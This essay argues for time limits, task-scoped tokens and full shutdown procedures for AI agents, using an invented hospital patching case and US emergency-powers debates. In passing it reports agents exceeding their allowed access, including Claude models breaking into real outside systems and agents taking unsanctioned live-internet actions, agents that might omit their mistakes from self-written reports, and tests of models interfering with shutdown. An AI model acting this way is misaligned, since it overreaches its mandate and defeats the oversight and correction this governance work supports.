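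There is some evidence that agents have prepared emergency changes under close human review. It is still a prediction that organisations will let agents change live systems unsupervised in an emergency, keep using them afterwards and gradually give them other work. The prediction is based on the deadlines, the sales pitches and what happened to other emergency systems.

### How an agent's authority differs from an app's

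COVIDSafe could record nearby phones and upload the list. To make it do anything else, its developers would have had to release a new version, which outsiders could have examined. Somebody can give an AI agent a new job by typing a sentence, without changing its software. That person may be the only one who knows that the agent's purpose has changed.

The harm this can do depends on the agent's credentials. A credential is a key, token or password that proves to a computer system that its holder may act, and its scope is the list of actions and resources it allows. Ordinary patching software also often has administrator access to hundreds of servers, but it can do only what its developers built it to do. An agent with the same credential can attempt anything a human administrator could do with it, such as reading a database or deleting an account. Even if the agent's developer has trained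 it to refuse harmful requests, it may carry out one that does not look harmful, such as a request to clear out old accounts.

An agent can also replace people who might have objected. In Zhengzhou, two officials relied on three others to turn the bank depositors' health codes red, and any of the three could have refused or told somebody. An official who had an agent with access to the health code system might have been able to change the codes alone.

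Some agents can start other agents to share the work. The new agents also need credentials and may still be running after the first one finishes, so a manager who approved one agent may be responsible for a dozen. Agents can also keep a memory, usually notes from past tasks that they use in later ones. After patching hundreds of servers, an agent might have notes on what each server does, who uses it and its weak points. These notes make the agent better at its job but would also be very useful to an attacker.

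Other work comes to depend on the agent, much as hospitals came to depend on Palantir's software. Staff stop keeping their own list of servers because the agent has one, and colleagues start using its reports in their weekly work. An agent can become hard to replace faster than an ordinary product does, because staff can give it another task without buying or installing anything.

### An invented example: a hospital network

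In this invented example, a hospital network has 400 servers and six administrators. On day 1 it learns of a critical flaw in software that runs on every server, and attacks have already begun. The head of security gives an AI agent administrator access to all the servers "until the patching is done". The agent starts four helper agents, one for each hospital site, and together they finish patching on day 10.

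| Day | What changes | Who approves it | Why it looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent installs the emergency patch and reads server logs for signs of a break-in | Head of security | The administrators would need about three weeks to do this by hand |
| 10 | The emergency ends, and the agent keeps its access | Nobody, though the head of IT operations knows | The supplier has warned that a second patch may follow |
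| 30 | The agent takes over routine updates | Head of IT operations | It patched 400 servers with two brief faults, and the staff are months behind |
| 55 | The agent removes the accounts of people who have left | Director of human resources | An auditor found hundreds of old accounts that attackers could use |
| 80 | The agent reads logs to find staff who open patients' records without good reason | Privacy officer | A patient has complained about snooping, and the agent already reads the logs |

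By day 90 the agent does all three of the new jobs, and two of the six administrators have moved to other projects.

Nobody gave the agent new access after day 1. One of the 400 servers held the directory of staff accounts, so administrator access already included the power to remove those accounts. The agent could read the logs because the hospital needed to check for break-ins, as CISA requires of federal agencies in its most urgent cases. The emergency access had become a standing permission, which stays valid whether or not a current task needs it. The hospital will never review the agent's access if it holds reviews only when somebody asks for more.

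Each manager had the authority to approve the new task and a decent reason to do it. But the head of security had accepted the risk of administrator access for one urgent job, and nobody later asked whether the other jobs justified the same access. Nobody was responsible for withdrawing the access on day 10. Like Balakrishnan's promise about TraceTogether, the head of security's promise included no date and no named person to decide when the work was finished.

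The possible harm also changed as the agent took on new tasks. A faulty update may stop a server until an administrator restores it. If the agent wrongly concludes that a doctor on parental leave no longer works there, the doctor may return for a night shift and be unable to open a patient's records. A mistake in the log reviews could lead to a disciplinary hearing for a nurse who had a good reason to look at a file. The agent's record of two faults in 400 patches, which persuaded the head of IT operations on day 30, is not evidence that it can judge people's behaviour.

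The routine updates on day 30 are mostly expansion, because they are close to the original task. The clearest function creep is on day 80, when the hospital starts monitoring its own staff with logs that the agent had read to catch intruders. This resembles Longo's example of drone operators, whose fatigue readings could end up in their evaluations.

A real hospital might well stop this sooner, because a trade union could object to the monitoring or a lawyer could ask on what basis the agent reads the logs. The example shows that a series of sensible approvals can produce an arrangement that nobody would have approved on day 1, but not how often this happens.

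### When it makes sense to keep the agent

The head of IT operations had a reasonable case on day 10. New flaws keep appearing, AI helps people find them faster, and attackers can automate what they do with each patch. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that the FBI now urges organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching. Unlike a pandemic, which eventually ends, one software emergency may soon be followed by another.

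If the hospital removes the agent and another flaw appears on day 40, it will have to set up the agent's access again while attacks are under way, and it will have lost whatever the agent learned about the servers. Deniz's client had no reliable inventory when the PHP flaws became public, so the team had to make one during the emergency. Deniz concluded that this work should happen in advance.

But much of this supports keeping the preparation, which does not require keeping the access. A hospital can keep an up-to-date list of its servers and a tested way of bringing the agent back, and still withdraw the agent's administrator rights between emergencies. How well this works depends on how often emergencies come. If Beardsley is right that three-day deadlines are frequent, repeatedly removing and restoring access would waste time and might cause mistakes. If they come twice a year, standing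 access to 400 servers is a large risk to take to save a few hours.

Keeping the agent is justified if it continues the job it did in the emergency and the hospital has checked how well it did that job. The check should cover patches that failed or broke something, as well as the number installed. Somebody should approve the permanent job as a new decision, with access that fits the job, and the remaining staff should still be able to patch the most important servers by hand. On day 30 the hospital could probably have met these conditions for routine updates. But the agent had a record only of installing patches, and neither that record nor the need for fast patching justified letting it remove accounts or monitor staff.

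## End dates for an AI agent's authority

The hospital in the example gave its agent administrator access "until the patching is done", without saying who would decide when it was done. A written mandate could settle this in advance by setting out what the agent may do, when its authority ends and how somebody can renew it, much as a sunset clause does for a law.

US rules on national emergencies show what an AI agent's emergency mandate should avoid. A president who declares an emergency can use powers in more than 130 statutory provisions, and 51 emergencies were active on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest, on Iran, has lasted 47 years. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will", in an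 abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

### A date or an event

Granting an agent authority "until the patching is done" ties that authority to the need for it, but the patching may never be completely done. If one old server out of 400 cannot take the patch, the agent keeps its access to the other 399. A fixed date avoids this, but it may come before the agent has finished, or leave the agent with access for days after the work is done.

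The mandate can set both an end date and an ending event, and end the agent's authority at whichever comes first. The event should be one that two people would agree has happened, such as every server on a list being either patched or offline.

Proposals to reform US emergencies rely on short fixed periods. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to start limiting presidents' emergency powers, and EconoTimes gives the details of the plan he developed with Braver. The Brennan Center and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have similar plans:

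| Proposal | How long an emergency lasts without Congress | How it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Somin and Braver | 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session | New legislation |
| Cato Institute | 20 days or a similarly brief period | Approval by Congress, and again for each further year |
| Brennan Center | 30 days | Approval by Congress |

The exact number of days matters less than what the plans have in common, which is that an emergency ends unless Congress acts.

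### Who can end it, and what happens if nobody does

A US emergency can continue without Congress's approval. Congress could once end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court rejected that procedure in 1983, so Congress now generally needs to pass a law, which the president can veto. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress did pass a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition. But a president who vetoes such a resolution can keep the emergency going unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override.

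Any one of several managers should be able to end an agent's mandate, and continuing it should require a decision by somebody who doesn't depend on the agent. For example, if a hospital's head of IT operations has a backlog that the agent can clear, he or she will rarely think the emergency is over.

An AI agent's authority should end automatically unless someone decides to extend it. Otherwise, access may continue because people forget to revoke it, which is probably the most common reason for access to outlast a job. An abrupt stop could damage a server halfway through an update, so the agent should be allowed to finish or undo that update but not start another. This exception needs its own short time limit because such exceptions can last a long time. The equivalent rule for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets surveillance continue for nine months.

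### What renewal should require

A request for renewal should show that the emergency continues, that the agent has done the job well and that staff cannot reasonably finish it themselves. The hospital should decide on day 1 what results would be good enough, for example faults on no more than one server in 50. By day 14 staff will be used to the agent and may accept whatever results it has produced. French legislators extended their video experiment without setting any such standard.

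The request should also list everything the agent did. Some earlier US reform bills would have required presidents to tell Congress what they had done under an emergency, according to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*. Somebody should check the agent's list against the server logs, since the agent may leave out its mistakes if it writes the list itself.

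Requiring a new decision for each extension prevents automatic renewal, but the decisions can become routine, as they did during the 25 years of Britain's "temporary" terrorism law. A limit on the number of renewals guards against this. If the limit were two, an arbitrary number, the hospital would then have to either stop using the agent or approve it as a permanent tool through its ordinary procedures. Reaching the limit need not interrupt the work, but the hospital could no longer justify it as an emergency measure.

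Each new use should also need a new mandate, so that a manager can't give the agent another job just because it already has the access. It would be petty to apply this rule to every small variation, such as a second patch for the same software. But removing staff accounts would need a new mandate, because it is a different kind of action and affects different people.

A change of AI model should count as a new use too, because the old model's record is poor evidence about its replacement. Developers similarly commit to extra evaluations at "trigger points" under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These points can depend on the computing power used in training, the stage of development or who has access (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

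### A mandate for the hospital's agent

On day 1 the head of security could have issued this mandate:

1. The agent and its four helpers may install the emergency patch on the hospital's 400 servers and read server logs for signs of a break-in through the same flaw. They may do nothing else.
2. Their authority ends when every server has the patch or is offline, and no later than noon on day 14.
3. The head of security, the head of IT operations and the privacy officer can each end it sooner.
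4. Only the chief operating officer or a named deputy can renew it, for up to 14 days at a time and at most twice. They must report each renewal to the hospital's board.
5. A request for renewal must list the unpatched servers, the faults the agent caused and everything it did, and explain why staff cannot finish the work.
6. If nobody renews the mandate, the agent has one hour to finish or undo any update in progress.
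7. Any other job, or a different AI model, needs a new mandate.

On day 10 the last server gets its patch and the authority ends, four days before the final date. The supplier's warning about a second patch would not justify a renewal, because a possible patch is not yet an emergency. If nobody withdraws the access on day 10, the authority still ends on day 14.

By day 30 the agent has had no authority for almost three weeks. The head of IT operations can propose giving it routine updates as a permanent job. The approval might cover only those updates and come up for review after a year.

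No emergency authority could remain by day 90, because even two full renewals would have run out on day 42. The director of human resources and the privacy officer would each have needed a separate mandate for their tasks. The hospital might let the agent list old accounts, provided a person checks each one against the leave records before removing it. That check would protect the doctor on parental leave. The hospital could also approve staff monitoring, but the privacy officer would first have to make the case for it.

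However, a mandate is only a document, so the agent's administrator key would still work on day 15 unless somebody had cancelled it or set it to expire.

### A second emergency on day 8

Suppose attackers start using a flaw in the hospital's backup software on day 8, while the agent is still installing the first patch. The quickest response would be to extend the first mandate to cover both flaws. But if the hospital does this for every new flaw, and faces a new one every fortnight, the mandate will never end.

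A second mandate with its own job and final date is better. It needn't slow the work, because the agent can still install both patches during the same restart. If the backup software runs on 30 servers, the agent should lose its authority over the other 370 when it finishes the first job on day 10.

Even with separate mandates, a series of them could give the agent emergency access all year, just as the United States has accumulated 51 separate emergencies. Managers could also call a renewal a new emergency to avoid the limit on renewals. The hospital could therefore cap total emergency access, for instance at 60 days in any six months. Once the agent reached the cap, the hospital would have to decide whether the work had become permanent.

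This cap might take effect during an unusually bad run of attacks, when managers have the least time to think. But if Beardsley is right that three-day deadlines will be frequent, urgent patching is part of the hospital's normal work and needs permanent staff, permanent rules or both. The hospital should decide which before it reaches the cap.

### When the authority expires at a bad moment

The main objection to a hard end date is that it can remove a system people still need. On day 14 the hospital might have 60 unpatched servers and attackers inside its network.

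During the pandemic, all fifty US governors used sweeping emergency powers, and many state legislatures responded by taking powers away from them. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection". The worry is reasonable, because a legislature that reacts to the last emergency may leave nobody able to act in the next one. An end date is milder than abolishing a power, since the power remains available for a new emergency. But a short limit can do similar harm if the people who have to renew the power cannot meet in time, which may be why Somin and Braver would vary their limit with Congress's calendar.

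A hospital can renew a mandate much faster than Congress can pass a law. The chief operating officer could read a one-page request and question the head of security in half an hour. The hospital can prepare the request from day 11, set the expiry for noon on a working day and make sure the deputy is available. The chief operating officer should still look at the evidence and be free to refuse. A reminder with a button marked "extend" would save a few minutes, but it would let the officer renew the mandate without looking at the evidence.

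Some agents, such as one dispatching ambulances during a flood, would need a different default. People could die if that agent stopped at noon, even if somebody renewed its authority an hour later. After the deadline, its mandate could instead limit it to recommending where to send ambulances, with a person giving each order. This would work only if enough trained staff were on duty. The NHS's difficulty in leaving Palantir suggests that an organisation should test such a fallback before it relies on the agent.

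### Time limits and checks in AI rules

France's video surveillance law, which now runs until the end of 2030, is a recent example of a legal end date on the use of AI. Other rules check AI systems at particular moments. China, for example, requires providers of certain public generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese AI regulation as centred on "entry points". Such a check can keep out a bad system, but it does not require anyone to review later whether a system that passed is still needed.

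China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 divide the response to an incident in a generative AI service into four phases, from prevention to recovery, and call for providers to assess their own response afterwards. That assessment would be a natural time to withdraw any exceptional access. Both documents treat AI as a possible cause of an emergency, so they offer only indirect guidance on an agent that helps to deal with one.

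### The debate over emergency powers and AI

Governments are also considering emergency powers to stop AI systems. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In November 2026, California published recommendations for a similar state power (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). As outlined, another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would allow action against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that this phrase and California's "emergency" both leave officials to judge when they apply.

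In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Kevin Frazier argues that fear of catastrophic AI risk may normalize officials' use of emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". The best reason to share this worry is that a feared catastrophe has no natural end. A pandemic fades, but people could fear an AI disaster for as long as advanced AI exists, and an emergency declared over that fear might last as long as the one over Iran.

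Some people have asked for such a declaration. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* called it "reasonable to declare a national emergency now" and argued that the president should use war powers to take some control of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders also called AI a national emergency on 2 December 2026, but only the president can formally declare one, and Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). His speech is therefore weak evidence for Frazier's concern.

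The best argument for creating emergency powers in advance is that an unprepared government will have to improvise. *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (The Progressive, April 2026) criticized state AI bills for covering continuing oversight but including nothing for a crisis. The shutdown proposals have since begun to fill that gap. Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) had earlier encouraged research into which powers state legislatures might need after an AI emergency, "and for how long".

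A legislature can prepare a power in advance and still require an actual emergency before anyone uses it, but it is hard to decide how narrow the trigger should be. Anthropic has reportedly shown lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics object that this would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. A narrow trigger makes abuse harder, but officials may act too late. A short time limit makes the choice easier, because a legislature can accept a somewhat broader trigger if every shutdown order lapses within days unless someone justifies it again.

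In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defend a general test that courts could apply to "transformative" emergency measures, which do more than restore the situation before the crisis. A court would uphold such a measure only if it had broad bipartisan support, did not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups and had a time limit. Of three US examples, President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, while President Biden's student loan forgiveness and President Trump's border wall fail. Their best argument is that governments already use emergencies to pursue wider goals, so courts need a way to tell acceptable measures from abusive ones.

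Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, called the consensus requirement "arbitrary and amorphous", as Chachko and Linos report. Schmidt and Kimbrell's strongest point is that fear can produce a false consensus during a crisis. Chachko and Linos accept this but reply that the non-discrimination rule acts as a check and the time limit stops a consensus based on fear from becoming permanent. The non-discrimination rule is only a partial check, since a measure can burden everybody equally and still be a product of fear. The time limit is a better safeguard, provided that renewal requires the same broad support as the original measure.

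This exchange was not about AI, but the point about fear applies to the hospital. Every manager might agree to give an agent administrator access on day 1, while attacks are under way, but their agreement on day 14 would be better evidence that the access is justified. The court test is harder to apply because no judge would routinely review the hospital's mandate, and the executives who issued it could rewrite it. Reporting renewals to the board provides some oversight, but much less than an independent court would.

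## Permissions limited by task and time

The hospital's mandate ends the agent's authority on day 10, but the hospital's servers can't check the mandate. They check credentials, so the hospital has to build the same limits into the credentials it gives the agent.

### How software gets permission to act

Suppose the agent wants to install the emergency patch on a server that stores X-ray images. Whether the server accepts the command depends on five things:

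- The agent's identity is the name it acts under, such as "patching agent, north site".
- Its credential might be a token that it received for this job.
- The credential's scope might cover only installing one named patch on this server.
- The expiry is the time after which the server rejects the credential.
- Revocation cancels the credential before that time.

A token is a credential that a central service issues after checking who is asking for it. Before tokens were common, a website that needed data from a user's account on another site would ask for the password, log in as the user and take any data it could use, according to IDPro, a professional association for digital identity specialists. A token can give the same website access to only one set of data for an hour.

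AI agents have revived the old habit of sharing passwords. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people now commonly give their own passwords to agents. If a hospital administrator did this and the agent deleted a colleague's account, the log would record the deletion as the administrator's. NIST wants every agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

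NIST also criticises fixed, long-lasting keys. Anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. Some newer tokens work only if the holder also proves it has a second, secret key, so a thief can do little with the token alone.

Instructing an agent to do only one task doesn't limit what its credentials allow. If the head of security tells an agent to "only install patches" but gives it an administrator key, it can still delete accounts. The surrounding system has to enforce the limits, as Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several security incidents shows. The instructions in those incidents described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given Claude models internet access, and they broke into real outside systems. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes British tests in which agents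 took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The agents didn't have to escape the test environment, because the range of actions available to them was "simply broader" than the testers intended.

Narrow permissions may not be enough to contain an agent. NIST warns that agents can exploit flaws or find forgotten credentials to get more access. The hospital in the example had hundreds of old staff accounts. If the agent could find the password to one of them, limiting its own key would not have been enough.

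### Access for one job at a time

Just-in-time access is permission that begins when a task needs it and ends with the task. The hospital could arrange it like this:

1. The head of security enters the mandate into a token service, the software that issues tokens. The entry lists the 400 servers, the patch and the final deadline of noon on day 14.
2. When a helper agent is ready to patch a server, it requests a token.
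3. The service checks that the mandate is in force, that the server is on the list and that it still needs the patch. It then issues a token for that patch on that server, valid for one hour.
4. If the work takes longer, the helper requests another token and the service repeats its checks.
5. Once the server has the patch, the service issues no more tokens for it.

The difference from a standing permission is easy to calculate in server-days. One server-day gives the agent access to one server for one day, and a round of patching takes two hours of access per server.

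| Arrangement | Calculation | Total access |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission from day 10 to day 90 | 400 servers × 80 days | 32,000 server-days |
| One round of patching | 400 servers × 2 hours | About 33 server-days |
| A round every week for 80 days | 11 rounds × 400 servers × 2 hours | About 370 server-days |

The standing permission gives almost a thousand times as much access as one round of patching. The hospital would probably patch more than once in 80 days, so the weekly figure is a fairer comparison, but it is still about 1% of the standing access.

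Just-in-time access also limits how much the agents can reach at once. If each of the four helpers works through 100 servers one by one, only four servers are open at any moment. Each helper would need 200 hours, or just over eight days, so they could finish by day 10 if they worked around the clock.

Server-days are a crude measure because they count every server equally. One of the 400 holds the directory of staff accounts, and two hours of full control over it could do more damage than 80 days of full control over a print server. The hospital therefore has to limit what the agent can do as well as how long it has access. This is difficult because installing software usually requires administrator rights. One solution is a small installer on each server that holds those rights and accepts only patches from the software's developers. The agent can start the installer but do nothing else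 on the server.

A person cannot sensibly approve every token. With 400 servers and six administrators, each administrator would get about 67 requests even if every server needed only one. NIST compares this overload to attackers flooding people with login prompts until somebody accepts one. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci adds that people may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. Bucci wants checks to be stricter for actions with more serious consequences. The hospital could approve the list of servers once, let the token service handle routine requests, and keep individual approval for the few servers, such as those in intensive care, where a fault might hurt a patient.

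The token service adds its own risks. If it fails, patching stops at all four sites, and an attacker who controlled it could issue tokens for every server. The hospital would have to protect and test it more carefully than most of its other computers, which is a burden for six administrators. NIST acknowledges that just-in-time access is not yet in general use, and this burden may be one reason.

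### When somebody forgets to revoke access

Suppose instead that the head of security gives the agent a key on day 1 that lasts 90 days. The work ends on day 10 and nobody cancels the key, so it keeps working for another 80 days. A one-hour token would stop working within an hour of the work ending. Long access periods are not unusual. For example, outside contractors on the NHS data platform have to renew their access only every three months.

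Short-lived tokens help only if renewal depends on whether the job is still authorised. Agent software can request a new token automatically every hour, and a service that checks only the agent's identity will keep issuing them. The hospital's temporary permission would then become a standing one. Bucci uses the term "ghost execution" for cases where valid credentials still authorise actions after their purpose has ended. To prevent this, the token service has to check before issuing each token that the mandate is still in force and, after day 14, that the chief operating officer or the named deputy has renewed it.

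Revocation also may not take effect immediately. Many servers check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the service that issued it, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires. IDPro therefore considers a token's lifetime especially important for organisations that cannot revoke tokens in real time. Even with real-time revocation, Bucci points out, a command and its cancellation can arrive at almost the same moment, and the command may be carried out first.

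No single token lifetime suits every system. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for scientific computing services, advises setting the lifetime according to how hard the token is to steal, how much harm its loss would cause and what other safeguards exist. It says that users, operators and security experts disagree about the best length. At the hospital, leftover access would expire sooner with five-minute tokens than with one-hour tokens, but a ten-minute fault in the token service could interrupt updates halfway, so an hour seems a reasonable compromise.

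Short-lived tokens do little against attackers who have taken control of the agent itself. The attackers could make it request new tokens for as long as the mandate lasts, so the hospital still needs to set an end date for the mandate.

### Breaking the glass

Break-glass access is exceptional access that an organisation reserves for emergencies. The name comes from the glass over a fire alarm.

If attackers disabled the hospital's token service on day 3, the agent could no longer patch anything. A server should normally refuse a request if it cannot confirm the sender's authority. Bucci accepts that emergency access can be an exception, because refusing may do more harm than continuing, but wants designers to justify the exception explicitly.

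The hospital could keep a few emergency credentials in a safe. Using one would alert the head of security and the privacy officer, and the credential would stop working after four hours. On the next working day, somebody outside the patching team would review everything done with it, and the hospital would then replace it. A person should hold these credentials, because an agent that can use them whenever it judges this necessary effectively has a standing permission.

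The access the hospital gave its agent on day 1 was as urgent as break-glass access but had none of these controls. Nobody scheduled a review or planned to replace the key.

Organisations should also count how often staff use emergency credentials. If the hospital's staff open the safe every week, either the ordinary permissions are too narrow or staff are bypassing them. The hospital should find out which before making the emergency credentials easier to get.

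### Passing permission to other agents

When the hospital's main agent starts a helper, the helper should receive no more authority than the main agent has, a rule specialists call attenuation. The helper at the north site might get permission to install the patch on 100 servers but not to read logs, and that permission would expire no later than the main agent's. The same rule would apply to any agent the helper started, so that agent could not reach the other 300 servers either.

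Bucci argues that forbidding all delegation for safety backfires, because an agent that cannot pass on a smaller permission tends to share its own credential. The helper then gets all of the main agent's permissions.

Even with attenuation, an agent can combine permissions it received from different people. Suppose the security team lets a helper read server logs, and a manager lets it send emails outside the hospital. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the helper send details about staff and patients to anyone. A check at each delegation would miss this because neither the security team nor the manager passed on more than they had.

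Somebody therefore has to look at all the permissions together. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, treats a main agent and its helpers as one system for authorisation. At the hospital, the head of security would then have to approve what the five agents could do between them, including any permissions other managers wanted to add.

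Helpers may disappear when they finish their work, which makes it hard to find out later who authorised what. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a token that records who the work is for and which agent first obtained access, and keeps both facts unchanged throughout the task. The token also carries information about the chain of agents. An investigator could use it to trace a faulty update at the north site back to the main agent and the person it was working for.

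Such records need to connect each permission to the exact action that followed. Bucci describes a system that signed permissions and requests separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. The solution was to cover both with a single signature.

### One log, two purposes

A scope names actions and resources, but not purposes. The hospital's mandate lets the agent read server logs for signs of a break-in. A log line might show that a nurse's account opened a patient's record at 2:14 a.m. The security team would use that line to check whether somebody had stolen the nurse's password, but on day 80 the privacy officer wants to use it to check whether the nurse was snooping. Both jobs require the same permission, so the server cannot distinguish them.

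Singapore's police needed a legal power that overrode the stated purpose of TraceTogether. The hospital's privacy officer only has to type a new request.

Narrowing the agent's access reduces the problem. To look for intruders, the agent mostly needs login times, network addresses and the number of records each account opened. The hospital could remove patients' names from the logs and replace staff names with codes, which would make it harder to monitor individuals. But whoever investigates a stolen password eventually has to know whose it was, and the list that links codes to names would make monitoring possible again.

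The hospital could also attach a purpose label to each token, such as "break-in check", and set the log server to reject tokens without an approved label. On day 80 the privacy officer would then have to ask for a new label or knowingly use the wrong one. Either would leave a record, whereas without labels the change of purpose could go unnoticed. But an agent with the correct label can still use what it reads for something else. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for tokens, already lets requests include a purpose, but Bucci points out that the extension cannot end the permission when the purpose ends.

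Separate approval means that someone who does not benefit from a new use has to agree to it. The privacy officer would normally be a good choice to approve access to logs, but on day 80 the privacy officer is the one asking, so the chief operating officer should decide. This works only if the approver can independently check the reason for the request. In Mainz, the health office reportedly got Luca's guest list by simulating an infection. The hospital's security team could similarly claim that it suspected a break-in.

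An auditor can compare the stated purpose with what happened afterwards. If a "break-in check" produced a list of nurses for the human resources department, the mismatch would be obvious. Auditing is probably the best of these methods for catching misuse, because it relies less on what people say they intend. However, the auditor may arrive after a nurse has faced a disciplinary hearing. An agent might also store what it read in its memory and use it weeks later, when the log would show no new access.

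The World Economic Forum's playbook offers a way to catch a change of purpose earlier. It proposes a written authorisation for each use of an agent, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile records the agent's scope, authority and controls, the evidence required, the people accountable for it and how often they must reauthorise it. A named person must also approve any material change in the agent's capability, access or context.

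The word "context" matters here because the hospital's agent took on its three new jobs without any new access. The World Economic Forum defines context to include the workflow, the users and the types of data, so moving the agent from patching to staff monitoring would need approval even though its credential stayed the same. A manager could ignore the profile, but an auditor could then compare it with what the agent had done.

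### What official guidance covers so far

In September 2026, NIST and CISA completed guidance on how federal agencies and cloud companies should issue, check and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). It aims to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026). Following the guidance would protect the hospital from a thief who copied the agent's token, but it is much less relevant when a manager gives the agent a new job.

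Guidance specific to AI agents is at an earlier stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to a responsible person. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In a submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, wrote that current AI practices "frequently violate foundational security principles".

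NIST staff published a set of principles in October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed it as "Soliciting Comments" in mid-November. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

The hardest question Booth and colleagues raised is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be. This is fairly easy for patching, since the hospital has a list of servers and one patch. It is harder for investigating a break-in, because the agent may start with one server and find that the intruder moved on to ten others.

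The hospital could give the agent access to every log from the start, or make it ask before it moves to another server. Asking is usually better, because the requests would be few enough for a person to read and the agent could include the evidence that led it to the next server. If the intruder is moving faster than anyone can answer, the hospital has a good reason to use its break-glass access.

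Bucci's main criticism of existing standards is that they govern when a credential ends but not when the job behind it ends, and Bucci wants a new common standard to fix this. Organisations will probably need one when their agents work across each other's systems, since a server in one company cannot easily check a mandate held by another. The problem is smaller within a single hospital, because the hospital runs both the token service and the servers. It can connect the service to its own mandate without waiting for NIST or anyone else.

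## Shutting an AI agent down

Once its last access token expires, the hospital's agent can no longer open a server. But its notes, its scheduled jobs and any commands that other systems have already accepted remain. Stopping the AI model doesn't remove them either.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that only looks complete. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's program has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still pick it up and complete the reservation. Under MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use to reach tools and other agents, cancellation is a request and does not guarantee that the work has stopped.

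Zhu and Wang tested this in software. An action the agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the operator withdrew the agent's authority centrally but did nothing at the receiving system. The action failed in both runs where the operator added a block at the receiving system. Zhu and Wang wrote the tests themselves and used no real provider, so the results demonstrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

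### Eight steps for the hospital

Suppose the hospital decides on day 90 to retire its agent, which by then installs routine updates, removes old accounts and monitors staff. A full shutdown has eight steps:

| Step | What is left if the hospital skips it |
|---|---|
| 1. Find every copy and sub-agent | A helper at one site that goes on removing accounts |
| 2. Stop new tasks | Jobs that managers keep adding during the shutdown |
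| 3. Hand over unfinished work | A server halfway through an update, and a snooping case against a nurse that nobody closes |
| 4. Cancel credentials and scheduled jobs | An administrator key that still works, and a weekly update that runs with nobody watching |
| 5. Remove connections | A log server that keeps sending staff records to the agent's supplier |
| 6. Deal with memory and data | Notes on the weak points of 400 servers |
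| 7. Keep the records that law or audit requires | No evidence for a nurse who wants to challenge the agent's findings |
| 8. Have someone else check | Mistakes in the first seven steps |

### Finding the agents and stopping new work

The first step, finding the agents, is easy if the hospital has kept a register. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a register of each agent's owner, tools, memory stores and right to create sub-agents. Without one, staff would have to search the servers for running programs, the directory for accounts the agents use, and the supplier's bills for agents nobody remembers. The main agent might start another sub-agent during the search, so staff should search again after stopping new tasks.

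The same paper distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones. Suspension suits this stage of a shutdown because the agent could not take new jobs, but staff could still look up what it had been doing.

Some tests have examined whether AI models interfere with attempts to shut them down. Putting the controls out of the agent's reach is sensible whatever the results. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one example, a hardware design from the chip company NVIDIA that monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. NVIDIA says the design can isolate an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary.

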